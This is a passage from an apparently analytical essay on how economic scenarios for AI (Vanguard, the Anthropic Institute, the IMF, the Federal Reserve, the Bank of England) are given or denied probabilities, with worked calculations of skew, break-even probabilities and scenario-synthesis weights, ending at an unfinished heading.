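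Some respondents also had to be dropped because their answers conflicted. Each person's forecast for slow or moderate progress was calculated from their overall forecast and their forecast for rapid progress, and in some cases the result had a negative variance, which is impossible. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 15% chance and expects it to bring growth of about 8%, give or take two points, but puts the overall 90th percentile at 3.8%. The rapid scenario alone implies almost a 15% chance of growth above 3.8%, while the overall forecast allows only 10%. The paper's text gives the share of economists with such conflicts as 11% to 21%, depending on the question, but a table in its appendix shows about 6% to 16%. Economists who see a large difference between the scenarios are the most likely to give conflicting answers, so dropping them would tend to make the scenarios look less important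 than the full sample thinks they are.

A more basic objection is that two people forecasting growth under "rapid progress" can have different things in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this happens and would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the scenario's wording usually did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

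Respondents may also have read the scenario without fully absorbing it. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. If some of the surveyed economists were in the same position, they were forecasting for a milder scenario than the one they were given, and the variance they contribute partly reflects differences in the capabilities respondents assumed.

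This problem is much worse for 2045–49 because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, so the choice of scenario changed the date by only a couple of years. Someone who assumed that progress stops in 2030 would disagree profoundly with Bayesian Investor about what AI can do by 2045, but the decomposition would count their difference as one about economics. The blogger also doubts that anyone can separate capabilities from adoption that far ahead, since an AI able to found and run its own companies would not have to wait for existing firms to adopt it.

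## Economic scenarios for AI, with and without probabilities

Institutions that publish economic scenarios for AI usually provide less information than Karger and colleagues did. The asset manager Vanguard has published growth rates and probabilities for its scenarios, but not the probability-weighted average growth rate. The Anthropic Institute, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the chair of the US Federal Reserve have described scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

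### Vanguard's tug-of-war

*AI, demographics, and the U.S. economy*, written for Vanguard by Patterson, Raithatha and colleagues, describes the period from 2028 to 2040 as a contest between AI and the costs of an ageing population.

| Scenario | Probability | Average US growth, 2028–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy and productivity surges | 45–55% | 3.1% |
| AI disappoints and government deficits dominate | 30–40% | 1.0% |
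| The recent past continues, as the consensus expects | 10–20% | 2.0% |

In the first scenario, AI does more for productivity than the personal computer and the internet did. In the second, its effects are too modest to make up for growing government spending on older people. The paper finds "little support" for the third scenario, which is roughly what most professional forecasters expect.

The probabilities come from a statistical model of 15 variables, including productivity, deficits, inflation and interest rates, with quarterly data from 1890 to 2023. Its central equation is

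y_t = B₁y_(t−1) + … + B₅y_(t−5) + Cx_t + u_t

Here y_t is a list of 11 variables that influence each other over time, such as productivity and the deficit. The list x_t contains four more variables, which influence those 11 but do not respond to them: population growth, the population's age structure, geopolitical risk and temperature. The B and C terms measure the strength of these influences, and u_t is the unexplained remainder. So each quarter's values depend on those of the previous five quarters, plus outside influences and chance.

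The simulations start from official projections of rising deficits and assume that globalisation slows. They include a range of possible effects from AI, modelled on earlier technologies that changed the whole economy. Those technologies had their greatest effect on productivity growth after seven or eight years and sometimes lowered it at first. The paper calls its range conservative because AI's peak effect in the median forecast is well below that of electricity in the 1920s. Interest rates and deficits respond to growth and inflation in each simulation.

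The appendices don't explain how the simulations yield three probabilities, and refer readers to a companion paper for the forecasting method. The simplest reading is that a scenario's probability is the share of simulations that fall into it. In that case, the probabilities depend heavily on where the authors drew the lines between scenarios and on the range of effects they chose for AI, for which there are only a few historical precedents.

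### A mean next to the least likely outcome

The midpoints of Vanguard's ranges are 50%, 35% and 15%, which conveniently add up to 100%. They give a mean of

0.50 × 3.1 + 0.35 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 2.0 = 2.20%

Other combinations within the ranges give means between 2.10% and 2.31%. The means are approximate because Vanguard's growth rates are medians for each scenario. The average is within about 0.3 percentage points of the consensus scenario, which Vanguard considers the least likely of the three.

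A finance ministry that budgeted for 2.2% growth would plan for almost the same future as one that ignored AI. But on Vanguard's figures, actual growth would probably be about a percentage point a year higher or lower. Over 12 years, growth of 3.1% a year would make an economy 44% larger, compared with 13% at 1.0% a year.

### Why one skew number isn't enough

Vanguard's most likely scenario has growth of 3.1%, so the mean–mode gap is −0.9 points. By the Bank of England's measure, the risks are on the downside, which is fair because the most likely scenario is also the best one. But the gap doesn't show that most of the probability is in two separate places. The other measures from the first section don't show this either, and one of them becomes very unstable. The right-hand column shows the effect of moving one percentage point of probability from disappointment to the surge.

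| | Surge at 50% | Surge at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.20% | 2.22% |
| Median | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Mean–mode gap | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Balance of probability | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Quantile skewness | +0.05 | −1 |

Quantile skewness goes from almost zero to its lowest possible value because the median jumps from one side of the distribution to the other. In a forecast with one peak, the median usually lies where outcomes are common, so a small change in probability moves it only a little. Outcomes are rare between two peaks, so the median must move a long way to cover one more percentage point of probability.

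The mean–mode gap is stable here, but it can change sign when the two most likely scenarios are almost equally likely, as it nearly did for the superforecasters. Suppose the surge has a 45% probability, disappointment 40% and the consensus 15%. Moving three points from the surge to disappointment makes disappointment the most likely scenario and changes the gap from −1.0 to +1.0, even though the forecaster has become slightly more pessimistic.

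Two very different forecasts can also have the same gap. Suppose growth within each of Vanguard's scenarios follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, an invented figure. The mixture of these curves has two peaks, near 1.0% and 3.1%, with a low point between them at about 2.1%. Growth near the mean of 2.2% is about half as likely as growth near 1.0%. A two-piece normal curve with the same mode, mean and standard deviation as the mixture has a single peak at 3.1%, and growth near 2.2% is about twice as likely as growth near 1.0%. Both forecasts have a gap of −0.9, but only the mixture gives a planner reason to prepare for two distinct futures.

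### Are there really two peaks?

An ordinary bell curve can reproduce Vanguard's figures, even though they look like a forecast with two peaks. Suppose average growth is normally distributed with a mean of 2.2% and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, and outcomes fall into three groups: below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 2.25% ("consensus"), and above 2.25%.

| | Below 1.75% | 1.75% to 2.25% | Above 2.25% |
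|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, bell curve | 36% | 15% | 48% |
| Probability, Vanguard | 30–40% | 10–20% | 45–55% |
| Median growth, bell curve | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Median growth, Vanguard | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The bell curve matches every growth rate and falls within every range of probabilities. It has no skew by any of the measures, and its most likely growth rate is 2.2%. The middle group has a low probability only because it is half a percentage point wide, while the other two have no outer limit.

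This doesn't show that Vanguard's simulations follow a bell curve. Vanguard describes two mechanisms, a technological boom and a debt problem, which could well produce two peaks. But the published numbers fit either shape, so the gap of −0.9 might reflect the future of AI or only how Vanguard divided the outcomes. A histogram of the simulated growth rates would show which shape they follow.

The same doubt applies to the 80% chance that Vanguard (2025), in its outlook for 2026, gave to growth diverging from consensus expectations over the next five years. The outlook also put the chance of 3% growth in the US at up to 60% and the chance that AI disappoints at 25–30%. If the remaining 20% is the chance of consensus growth, the chance of the surge is 50–55%, and the growth rates from the earlier paper again give a mean of about 2.3%.

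A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that growth will diverge from the consensus may still agree completely with other forecasters. If growth follows a bell curve centred on a consensus of 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, it has an 80% chance of ending up more than a quarter of a point away. The claim is informative only if the forecaster says how far from the consensus growth must be to count as diverging.

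Vanguard also sells investment products, and its outlook cites the 25–30% chance of disappointment as a reason to hold bonds. The possibility of two sharply different futures is the usual argument for a diversified portfolio. The probabilities could still be right, but Vanguard's commercial interest is one more reason to want to see how it calculated them.

### The Anthropic Institute's three economies

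*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to the start of 2030. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. In the model, AI takes over or speeds up some tasks in office and professional jobs, and people who lose those jobs have to look for others.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
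|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work that is fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
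| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model economy grows by 2.0% a year and has 3.8% unemployment. Korinek and colleagues write that the three scenarios are not predictions, that "we attach no probabilities to them", and that none can yet be ruled out.

Output rises so unevenly across the scenarios because the model multiplies its assumptions. The first three assumptions are each between 2.5 and three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one (the model measures the productivity gain in logarithms, as 0.30 and 0.80). Their product, and therefore AI's effect on GDP, is 20 times as large. As a result, growth in the middle scenario is only three percentage points higher than in the modest scenario but ten points lower than in the extreme one.

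This produces upward skew even for someone whose views on each assumption are symmetric. Suppose, for illustration, that the modest and extreme assumptions are equally likely and always occur together. Halfway between them, AI could do 35% of tasks, it does 40% of that work, and the logarithmic gain is 0.55, for a product of 0.077. But the average of the modest and extreme products is 0.126, over 60% higher. So running the model with every assumption at its average would understate the average effect.

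The three scenarios also exclude the possibility that AI lowers growth or leaves it unchanged, so no set of probabilities could give expected growth below 2.4%. The model omits business cycles, financial disruption and catastrophic risks, any of which could lower growth, and rapid progress in robotics, which could raise it.

Growth in each scenario also depends on how readily investors supply capital when returns rise. If they do so fairly readily, as the authors assume, GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than without AI. It is 21% higher if they respond much less, and 43% higher if they supply as much capital as anyone wants at the current return. A mean forecast has to average over this uncertainty too.

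Economic data will be slow to show which scenario is happening, because the scenarios all start from the same measurements in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues note that the small effects on jobs so far fit both a modest scenario and the very beginning of a more extreme one.

### A survey that looks like a set of probabilities

The institute's researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI will be, how much people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find jobs. They ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and half of the results were between about 3% and 10%.

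In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the study, about 10% of respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario. This is the share of people who expect something like that scenario, not the probability that it will happen. If everyone surveyed thought it had a 30% chance, nobody would expect it, and the share would be zero.

The results have a long upper tail, with a quantile skewness of about +0.3, calculated from the 25th and 75th percentiles. Some of this skew may come from the respondents' answers, but the multiplication in the model would stretch the upper end even if those answers were symmetric.

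According to Anthropic, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. Both are judgements about probability, though nobody gave a number.

### The IMF's boom, bottleneck and bust

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) has a central forecast and alternatives. In the central forecast, the world economy grows by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. This forecast assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

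凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage, describes three AI scenarios from the IMF. In the first, widespread use of AI raises productivity, and the world economy grows strongly with little inflation. In the second, AI works as promised, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't meet demand. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth slows for a while, though the productivity gains eventually arrive. In the third, AI or the profits from it fall short, investors lose confidence, share prices crash, and investment in the US and exports from Asia fall. This would cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points.

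The IMF stressed that the crash scenario was not a forecast, and it did not indicate which scenario was more likely. But its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that current expectations were too high and that some turbulence would be hard to avoid even if AI eventually delivered its benefits.

The second scenario shows that the direction of skew can depend on the date. Supply bottlenecks reduce growth in the first few years, and productivity gains raise it later. A forecaster could therefore correctly report downside risk for 2028 and upside risk for the 2030s without changing any probabilities.

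### The Federal Reserve's scenarios without numbers

Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, outlined three paths in a speech on 16 November 2026. In the most optimistic, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), the economy grows persistently faster than its long-run average and stays close to full employment. In another, growth is also above average, but automation displaces workers and raises unemployment. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, quotes Warsh on the third, in which "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall", leading to a slowdown and a more notable rise in unemployment.

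Warsh called these scenarios illustrative, not forecasts, and EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) repeats this in its account of the published remarks. The scenarios include neither growth rates nor probabilities, so readers can't calculate anything from them. Growth is above average in two of the three scenarios and unemployment rises in two, but this doesn't mean that either outcome has a two-thirds chance.

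An official can rank scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In February 2026 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, described three scenarios for AI, including one in which a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". He added that the data so far fitted gradual adoption better, according to Fortune's *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible* (2026). Readers get some idea of which path Barr considered central, but can't tell how much less likely he thought the others were.

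### What a reader can calculate anyway

The growth rates in a set of scenarios determine how much each percentage point of probability matters, even if nobody knows the probabilities. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, moving one point from modest to extreme raises expected growth in 2030 by

0.01 × (15.4 − 2.4) = 0.13 percentage points

Moving one percentage point of probability from the modest scenario to the substantial one adds only 0.03 points to expected growth. Giving the extreme scenario a 14% chance, the same probability the economists gave to rapid AI progress, would add 1.8 points if all of it came from the modest scenario. So two forecasters who give the extreme scenario a 5% and a 15% chance differ by 1.3 points in the growth they expect, about as much as if they disagreed by 43 percentage points over modest versus substantial change.

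The same arithmetic works backwards. A reader can choose a mean–mode gap and calculate the probability of the extreme scenario that would produce it, which is a break-even probability. If the modest scenario is the most likely, the gap is

gap = 3 × P(substantial) + 13 × P(extreme)

If the substantial scenario is the most likely, the formula changes to

gap = 10 × P(extreme) − 3 × P(modest)

The table gives the probability of the extreme scenario in three cases.

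| Mean–mode gap | Modest most likely, substantial at 0% | Modest most likely, substantial at 20% | Substantial most likely, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Impossible | 11.5% |
| +0.5 points | 3.8% | Impossible | 15.4% |
| +1 point | 7.7% | 3.1% | 19.2% |
| +2 points | 15.4% | 10.8% | 26.9% |

In the middle column, the gap is at least 0.6 points because the substantial scenario alone creates a gap of that size. The skew could be downward only in the right-hand column. Someone who gives the substantial scenario a 50% chance sees upside risk to growth only if they give the extreme scenario more than an 11.5% chance.

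Unemployment has a different break-even point. In the same case, with the substantial scenario at 50%, mean unemployment exceeds the mode once the extreme scenario's probability rises above about 4.4%. If that probability is 8%, expected growth is about half a point below its most likely value, and expected unemployment is 0.3 points above its most likely value. The forecaster therefore sees a downside risk to growth and an upside risk to unemployment, both unfavorable, even though the extreme scenario combines a boom with mass unemployment.

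The IMF's scenarios allow a rougher calculation, because the report of the crash gives only its maximum effect. Each percentage point of probability given to the crash lowers expected global growth in 2028 by at most 0.013 points. If the crash were the only departure from the central forecast, its probability would have to be at least 15% to produce a gap of −0.2 points. Any chance of the optimistic scenario would raise the required probability.

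Break-even probabilities also help people who have to make a decision but don't trust any forecast. Suppose a government could spend $20 billion on preparing for mass retraining, which would save $400 billion in the extreme scenario and nothing in the others. The spending is worthwhile on average if the extreme scenario has more than a 5% chance. Officials who refuse to choose between 10% and 30% can still agree that the chance is above 5%. The method fails when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability.

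### The pull of the middle scenario

Most readers won't do these calculations. Charles Goodhart, a former Bank of England policymaker, considered scenarios more ad hoc than the fan chart and has warned that readers who see three scenarios take the middle one as central. They can therefore infer a most likely path from the layout even if the author refused to name one.

A reader who chose the middle growth rate from the Anthropic Institute's scenarios would take 5.4% as the central forecast for 2030. The public's median survey answers also produce roughly that figure, which makes the mistake easier. The surveyed economists' overall forecast of 2.5% for 2025–29 is much closer to the modest scenario. A reader who ignored the probabilities in Vanguard's scenarios and chose the middle growth rate would pick the one Vanguard considers least likely.

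Authors can use an even number of scenarios so that there is no middle one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did this in its 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which grouped 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 into four families. The IPCC explained that an even number helps to avoid the impression of a central case. It also declined to give any scenario a probability, which started a dispute that included most of the arguments now made over AI scenarios.

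### Schneider against Grübler and Nakicenovic

In 2001 the IPCC combined the emissions scenarios with climate models and projected that the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that such a range was of little use without probabilities. Risk depends on both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is, so a government deciding whether to prepare for 5.8°C needs some idea of how likely that is. Schneider argued that if the experts declined to estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would make their own guesses. He also showed that the chance of exceeding a dangerous level of warming depended on how someone combined the scenarios and the models, so guesses could differ widely.

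Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* a few weeks later. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, and that nobody can observe the twenty-first century more than once. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make about population, technology and policy, and these choices affect each other. They feared that experts who put probabilities on such scenarios would replace real uncertainty with a spurious consensus.

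Part of the disagreement is about what a probability is. If it has to be a long-run frequency, no AI scenario can have one, and nobody can justifiably call a scenario "most likely" either, though economic forecasters regularly do. Schneider was asking for degrees of belief, which people can hold about events that will happen only once.

The argument about choices is harder to answer. Unlike a forecast of an asteroid's path, a frightening forecast of unemployment might change the outcome by leading a government to prevent it. The problem is worse when the forecaster's own choices affect the outcome. Anthropic could help bring about the extreme scenario by building more capable AI, or delay it by slowing down, so any probability it published would partly reflect its own plans. A forecaster can handle this by giving probabilities conditional on a stated policy, as the AI Futures Project does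 when it assumes no deliberate slowdown.

The AI scenarios also give some support to the fear that percentages lend scenarios false authority. Vanguard's percentages are based on a model and 130 years of data, but dividing the outcomes differently could have changed which scenario looked most likely. Without the percentages, though, nobody could have discovered that a bell curve fits them equally well.

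### What readers did without the probabilities

Schneider's prediction that others would supply the probabilities came true within months. In a 2001 paper in *Science*, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. With equal weights, the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind are in the set. Adding another high-emissions scenario raises the probability of high emissions without any new evidence. Weighting the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios equally gives expected growth of 7.7% in 2030, because the extreme scenario gets a one-in-three chance.

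RCP8.5, the highest-emissions scenario in a later set of climate scenarios, also came without a probability, and many researchers and journalists treated it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more about the climate. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that RCP8.5 had been meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that it required an implausible expansion of coal use. They also argued that overstating the likelihood of extreme outcomes makes limiting climate change seem harder than it is. The IPCC's 2021 assessment described the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios as low, given recent developments in energy.

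That partly vindicated Schneider, two decades later. It doesn't prove that numerical probabilities in 2000 would have been accurate, and Grübler and Nakicenovic could argue that the likelihood fell partly because of choices people made since then, such as investing in cheap solar power. But readers who weren't given probabilities made their own assumptions about likelihood. Some gave every scenario the same weight, and others took an extreme one as the default.

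A verbal judgement like the IPCC's would stop readers from treating an extreme scenario as the expected one, but it isn't precise enough to measure skew. If the Anthropic Institute had called its extreme scenario unlikely, one reader might have taken that to mean a 1% chance and another 10%. If both gave the remaining probability to the modest scenario, their expected growth rates for 2030 would differ by 1.2 percentage points.

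## Inferring scenario weights from a reference distribution

When scenarios come without probabilities, readers can infer the weights from a separate forecast that covers the whole range of outcomes. They choose the weights that bring the mix of scenarios closest to that forecast. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called scenario synthesis.

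Adrian and colleagues designed the method for central banks, which often have scenarios and probabilities but no link between them. In December 2018, staff at the US Federal Reserve gave policymakers a set of scenarios and a probability distribution for growth in the same chapter of a briefing. Adrian and colleagues point out that a policymaker couldn't have found the chance of a recession starting in financial markets in either one, because the scenarios had no probabilities and the distribution didn't describe what would lead to each outcome.

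### How the method works

The first step is to turn each scenario into a distribution. Central banks usually publish a range of uncertainty only for their baseline (the central forecast) and a single path for each scenario. The method therefore starts from the baseline's distribution and changes it as little as possible until it agrees with the scenario's published figure. Statisticians call this entropic tilting, and the result has the form

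p_j(y) = k × e^(τ × s(y)) × p_0(y)

Here p_0 is the baseline's density and p_j is the scenario's. The function s(y) picks out the feature the scenario specifies, τ sets the strength of the tilt, and k makes the total probability equal to one. If the scenario specifies a mean and the baseline is a bell curve, tilting moves the curve to the new mean without changing its width. If the scenario specifies a median, tilting multiplies every probability above that median by one constant and every probability below it by another. For example, if the baseline gives growth above 4% a 20% chance and the scenario's median is 4%, the constants are 2.5 and 0.625.

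The tilted scenario inherits its uncertainty from the baseline, which is a serious limitation for AI forecasts. A forecaster who is fairly sure about growth in normal times should be much less sure about growth under rapid AI progress. Adrian and colleagues recommend that institutions produce a full distribution for each scenario where they can, especially when the scenario involves mechanisms missing from the baseline model.

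The next step is to choose a reference distribution, an outside estimate of the whole range of risks. It can come from a statistical model, a survey or someone's judgement.

The last step is to find the weights that bring the mixture of scenarios closest to the reference. The method measures closeness with a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the mixture and the reference, draws an outcome from the one chosen, and shows it to a player who knows both distributions. The player works out the probability that the outcome came from the wrong one. The average of this probability is the expected misclassification rate (EMR):

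EMR(α) = ∫ f(y|α) × p(y) / [f(y|α) + p(y)] dy

Here p is the reference and f is the mixture with weights α. The EMR reaches its maximum of 0.5 only if the two distributions are identical, and it falls slowly as they move apart. In an example from *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026), two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart still score about 0.4.

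The chosen weights maximise

log EMR(α) + 0.05 × (log α_0 + log α_1 + … + log α_J)

where α_0 is the baseline's weight and the others belong to the J scenarios. The weights must be positive and add up to one, and the baseline must weigh at least as much as any single scenario:

α_0 ≥ α_j for every j

Adrian and colleagues add this last rule, which is not mathematically necessary, because central banks build their scenarios around a central projection. The scenarios' combined weight can still exceed the baseline's. The sum of logarithms is a penalty that stops weights from falling to zero when scenarios are nearly interchangeable, and it pulls all the weights towards equality.

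The gap between 0.5 and the best EMR shows how far the scenarios fall short of the reference. If the gap is large, the forecaster can write new scenarios for the missing outcomes or cover them with an artificial "backstop", a very wide distribution. A heavy weight on the backstop indicates that the set is incomplete, but the backstop has no story to explain the risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has a baseline and one scenario, rapid AI, and divides economic growth into three ranges. All the numbers are invented.

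| | Below 2% | 2% to 4% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Rapid AI | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Reference | 30% | 50% | 20% |

With three ranges, the integral becomes a sum of three terms. For the baseline alone,

EMR = (0.40 × 0.30)/0.70 + (0.55 × 0.50)/1.05 + (0.05 × 0.20)/0.25 = 0.473

Rapid AI alone scores 0.440. A mixture with one third of its weight on rapid AI reproduces the reference exactly and scores 0.5. But every weight from 20% to 50% scores above 0.495, so these weights are hard to tell apart. Because the EMR is so flat here, even the small penalty moves the chosen weight on rapid AI from 33% to 40%.

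The next table repeats the calculation for a more cautious and a more optimistic reference.

| Reference (below 2%, 2% to 4%, above 4%) | Weight on rapid AI from the EMR alone | With the penalty | With the penalty and the baseline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (34%, 52%, 14%) | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Original (30%, 50%, 20%) | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| Optimistic (16%, 43%, 41%) | 80% | 66% | 50% |

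In the bottom row, a mixture with 80% on rapid AI would have matched the reference distribution exactly, but the forecaster's own baseline rule caps that weight at 50%, which hides much of the reference's optimism.

The method also can't discover skew that the reference lacks. Anyone who has the reference can calculate its mean, median and quantile skewness without using scenarios. The weights are useful for showing which of the available scenarios could account for the reference's skew.

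### The Bank of England's energy scenarios

In April 2026, while a conflict in the Middle East was disrupting energy supplies, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and named none of them as the central projection. The scenarios differ in energy prices and in second-round effects, which occur when workers and firms respond to higher inflation by raising wages and prices further.

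Bank staff later applied scenario synthesis to them. Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe several reference distributions in *Making scenarios add up* and report results for two. For inflation a year ahead, they used UK firms' expectations from the Decision Maker Panel, a regular survey. They dropped the baseline rule because there was no central projection.

| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | Fitted weight |
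|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oil peaks at $108 a barrel, then follows futures prices down | None | 2.9% | Almost zero |
| B | Same peak, slower fall | Modest | 3.2% | Nearly two thirds |
| C | Oil peaks at $130 and stays high for a long time | Strong | 5.6% | One third |

Treating the published inflation figures as means gives the mixture a mean of about 4.0%, 0.8 percentage points above Scenario B. This large upward skew comes from the firms' answers.

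The three scenarios together covered 99% of the risks in the central half of the firms' distribution. Brignone and colleagues explain that an outcome drawn at random from that part of the distribution would look consistent with the mixture 99 times out of 100. This doesn't mean that inflation has a 99% chance of following one of the three paths. Without Scenario C, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%, depending on the part of the distribution. The staff reported coverage only between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the figures don't show how well the scenarios cover the most extreme tenth of outcomes on either side.

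Brignone and colleagues also fitted the scenarios' model-based paths for the Bank's interest rate to a distribution derived from option prices. Scenarios A and B had similar paths and together received three fifths of the weight, while C received two fifths. The resulting mixture had two peaks, and the taller one, at lower rates, came from A and B. Scenario C mattered much more here than for inflation. Including it raised the mixture's coverage of the risks between the 50th and 90th percentiles from 41% to 94%.

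The second peak comes from the choice of scenarios. No scenario lies between B and C, so the mixture has little probability at the interest rates between them, regardless of how likely investors think those rates are. A fourth scenario with an intermediate path might have filled the gap.

### Why a fitted weight isn't a probability

According to Taylor, a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, Scenario C's energy prices were at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options. Investors therefore priced in only about a 5% chance of energy prices that high or higher, yet C received a third of the weight for inflation. These figures are consistent because C, the only scenario with inflation far above 3%, had to represent every way inflation could rise that far, including ones unrelated to oil.

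Scenario A's weight of almost zero is just as easy to misread. A year ahead, A and B differ by only 0.3 points of inflation, so either can largely replace the other in the mixture. B was slightly closer to what firms expected, so it received nearly all the weight that the two could have shared. A small change in the firms' answers might have shifted much of that weight to A, even if nobody had changed their mind about the war or energy prices.

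Committee members judged the scenarios' stories directly and reached different conclusions. In the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026), Andrew Bailey puts most weight on B and some on C, which is close to the fitted result. Dave Ramsden puts equal weight on A and B without completely ruling out C. Huw Pill thinks second-round effects could be stronger than assumed in each of the scenarios. The fitted weights don't show who was right, because we can infer little from firms' inflation expectations about which causes the firms had in mind.

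The Bank's scenarios also fail the first section's conditions for treating a mixture's weights as probabilities. For instance, they don't cover every possibility, since they leave out a brief energy shock with strong second-round effects. When the conditions aren't met, Adrian and colleagues call the weights measures of importance relative to a particular reference distribution and set of scenarios.

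Their example from December 2007, the month the recession began, shows how much the weights depend on the reference. The Federal Reserve's scenarios included a credit crunch that would shrink the economy slightly in 2008. Staff at the New York Fed, who could see stress building in funding markets, had put the chance of negative growth in 2008 at roughly 15%. Adrian and colleagues converted this forecast from average growth for the year to growth over its four quarters, which raised the chance to 25%. The credit crunch received a weight of 0.24 when they used that forecast as the reference, but 0.01 when they used a survey of professional forecasters, which implied a 7% chance of negative growth after the same conversion.

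Even the 0.24 is partly a result of the procedure. The baseline and two optimistic scenarios received exactly the same weight, which suggests that the baseline rule was limiting how much weight the scenarios could receive.

Adding another variable can also shift weight between similar scenarios. In the December 2018 scenarios, growth was 1.5% if households and firms reacted strongly to interest rates and 1.6% if foreign economies slowed. When Adrian and colleagues matched growth alone, these scenarios received 13% and 17% of the weight. Adding inflation changed the weights to 3% and 38%, because the foreign slowdown came with lower inflation and so fitted the reference distribution better.

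In the invented example, splitting rapid AI into two scenarios with identical growth figures, such as "automated research" and "automated offices", has a similar effect. The EMR depends only on their combined weight, but the penalty now counts rapid AI twice. With the original reference, the combined weight rises from 40% to about 50%. With the optimistic one, it rises from 50% to 67%, because the baseline rule limits each scenario separately. When two scenarios have identical projections, Adrian and colleagues drop one, but scenarios that differ slightly can cause much the same problem.

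These weights are hard to describe without making them sound like probabilities. In their own sample summary for December 2018, Adrian and colleagues refer to a 48% weight "on the Baseline materializing", which a reader could easily take as a 48% chance.

### Do scenarios need a central forecast?

Taylor argues that the Bank should keep producing a central forecast even when it doesn't publish one. To show what was missing in April, he adds a "Scenario T", for traditional, which uses futures prices for energy and the Bank's usual judgement about second-round effects. It lies between A and B. With T on the chart, readers can see that three of the four paths are near the middle of the distribution and C is far out on one side. The skew is much harder to see without T, because a reader might take B as the centre and A and C as equally distant alternatives.

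He also objects that energy prices and second-round effects both get worse from A to B and from B to C, so readers can't tell how much each contributes. Taylor fills in all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. The energy path explains most of the differences in the first year, while the strength of second-round effects matters more in the second and third. A central forecast gives readers a baseline for comparisons like these.

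Households, firms and investors usually want to know the most likely path. His broader concern is that if the central bank doesn't communicate one, "others will fill the vacuum" and, as with the climate scenarios, may choose badly.

The case for publishing scenarios alone is strongest when forecasters disagree about the starting point. In April 2026, a single path halfway between the committee members' views might have represented none of them. Adrian and colleagues describe a similar decision in April 2025, when the Bank of Canada published two scenarios without probabilities because uncertainty over US trade policy would have made any baseline look falsely precise. The Central Bank of Armenia has given up the single baseline.

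In June 2020, European Central Bank staff wrote mild, severe and very severe pandemic scenarios before choosing which one to publish as the baseline. This is a counterexample to Taylor's view that every scenario departs from a central case. AI forecasters could likewise describe several levels of capability and then decide which is most likely.

Scenario synthesis doesn't settle the dispute. Bank of England staff fitted weights without a central forecast, but they needed a reference distribution, which already contains a view about which outcomes are likely. The Bank published scenarios alone in only one report, in response to unusual uncertainty. In July, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) returned to a central projection, with a milder and an adverse scenario beside it. The committee judged that the risks to inflation were tilted to the upside.

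### What could serve as a reference for AI?

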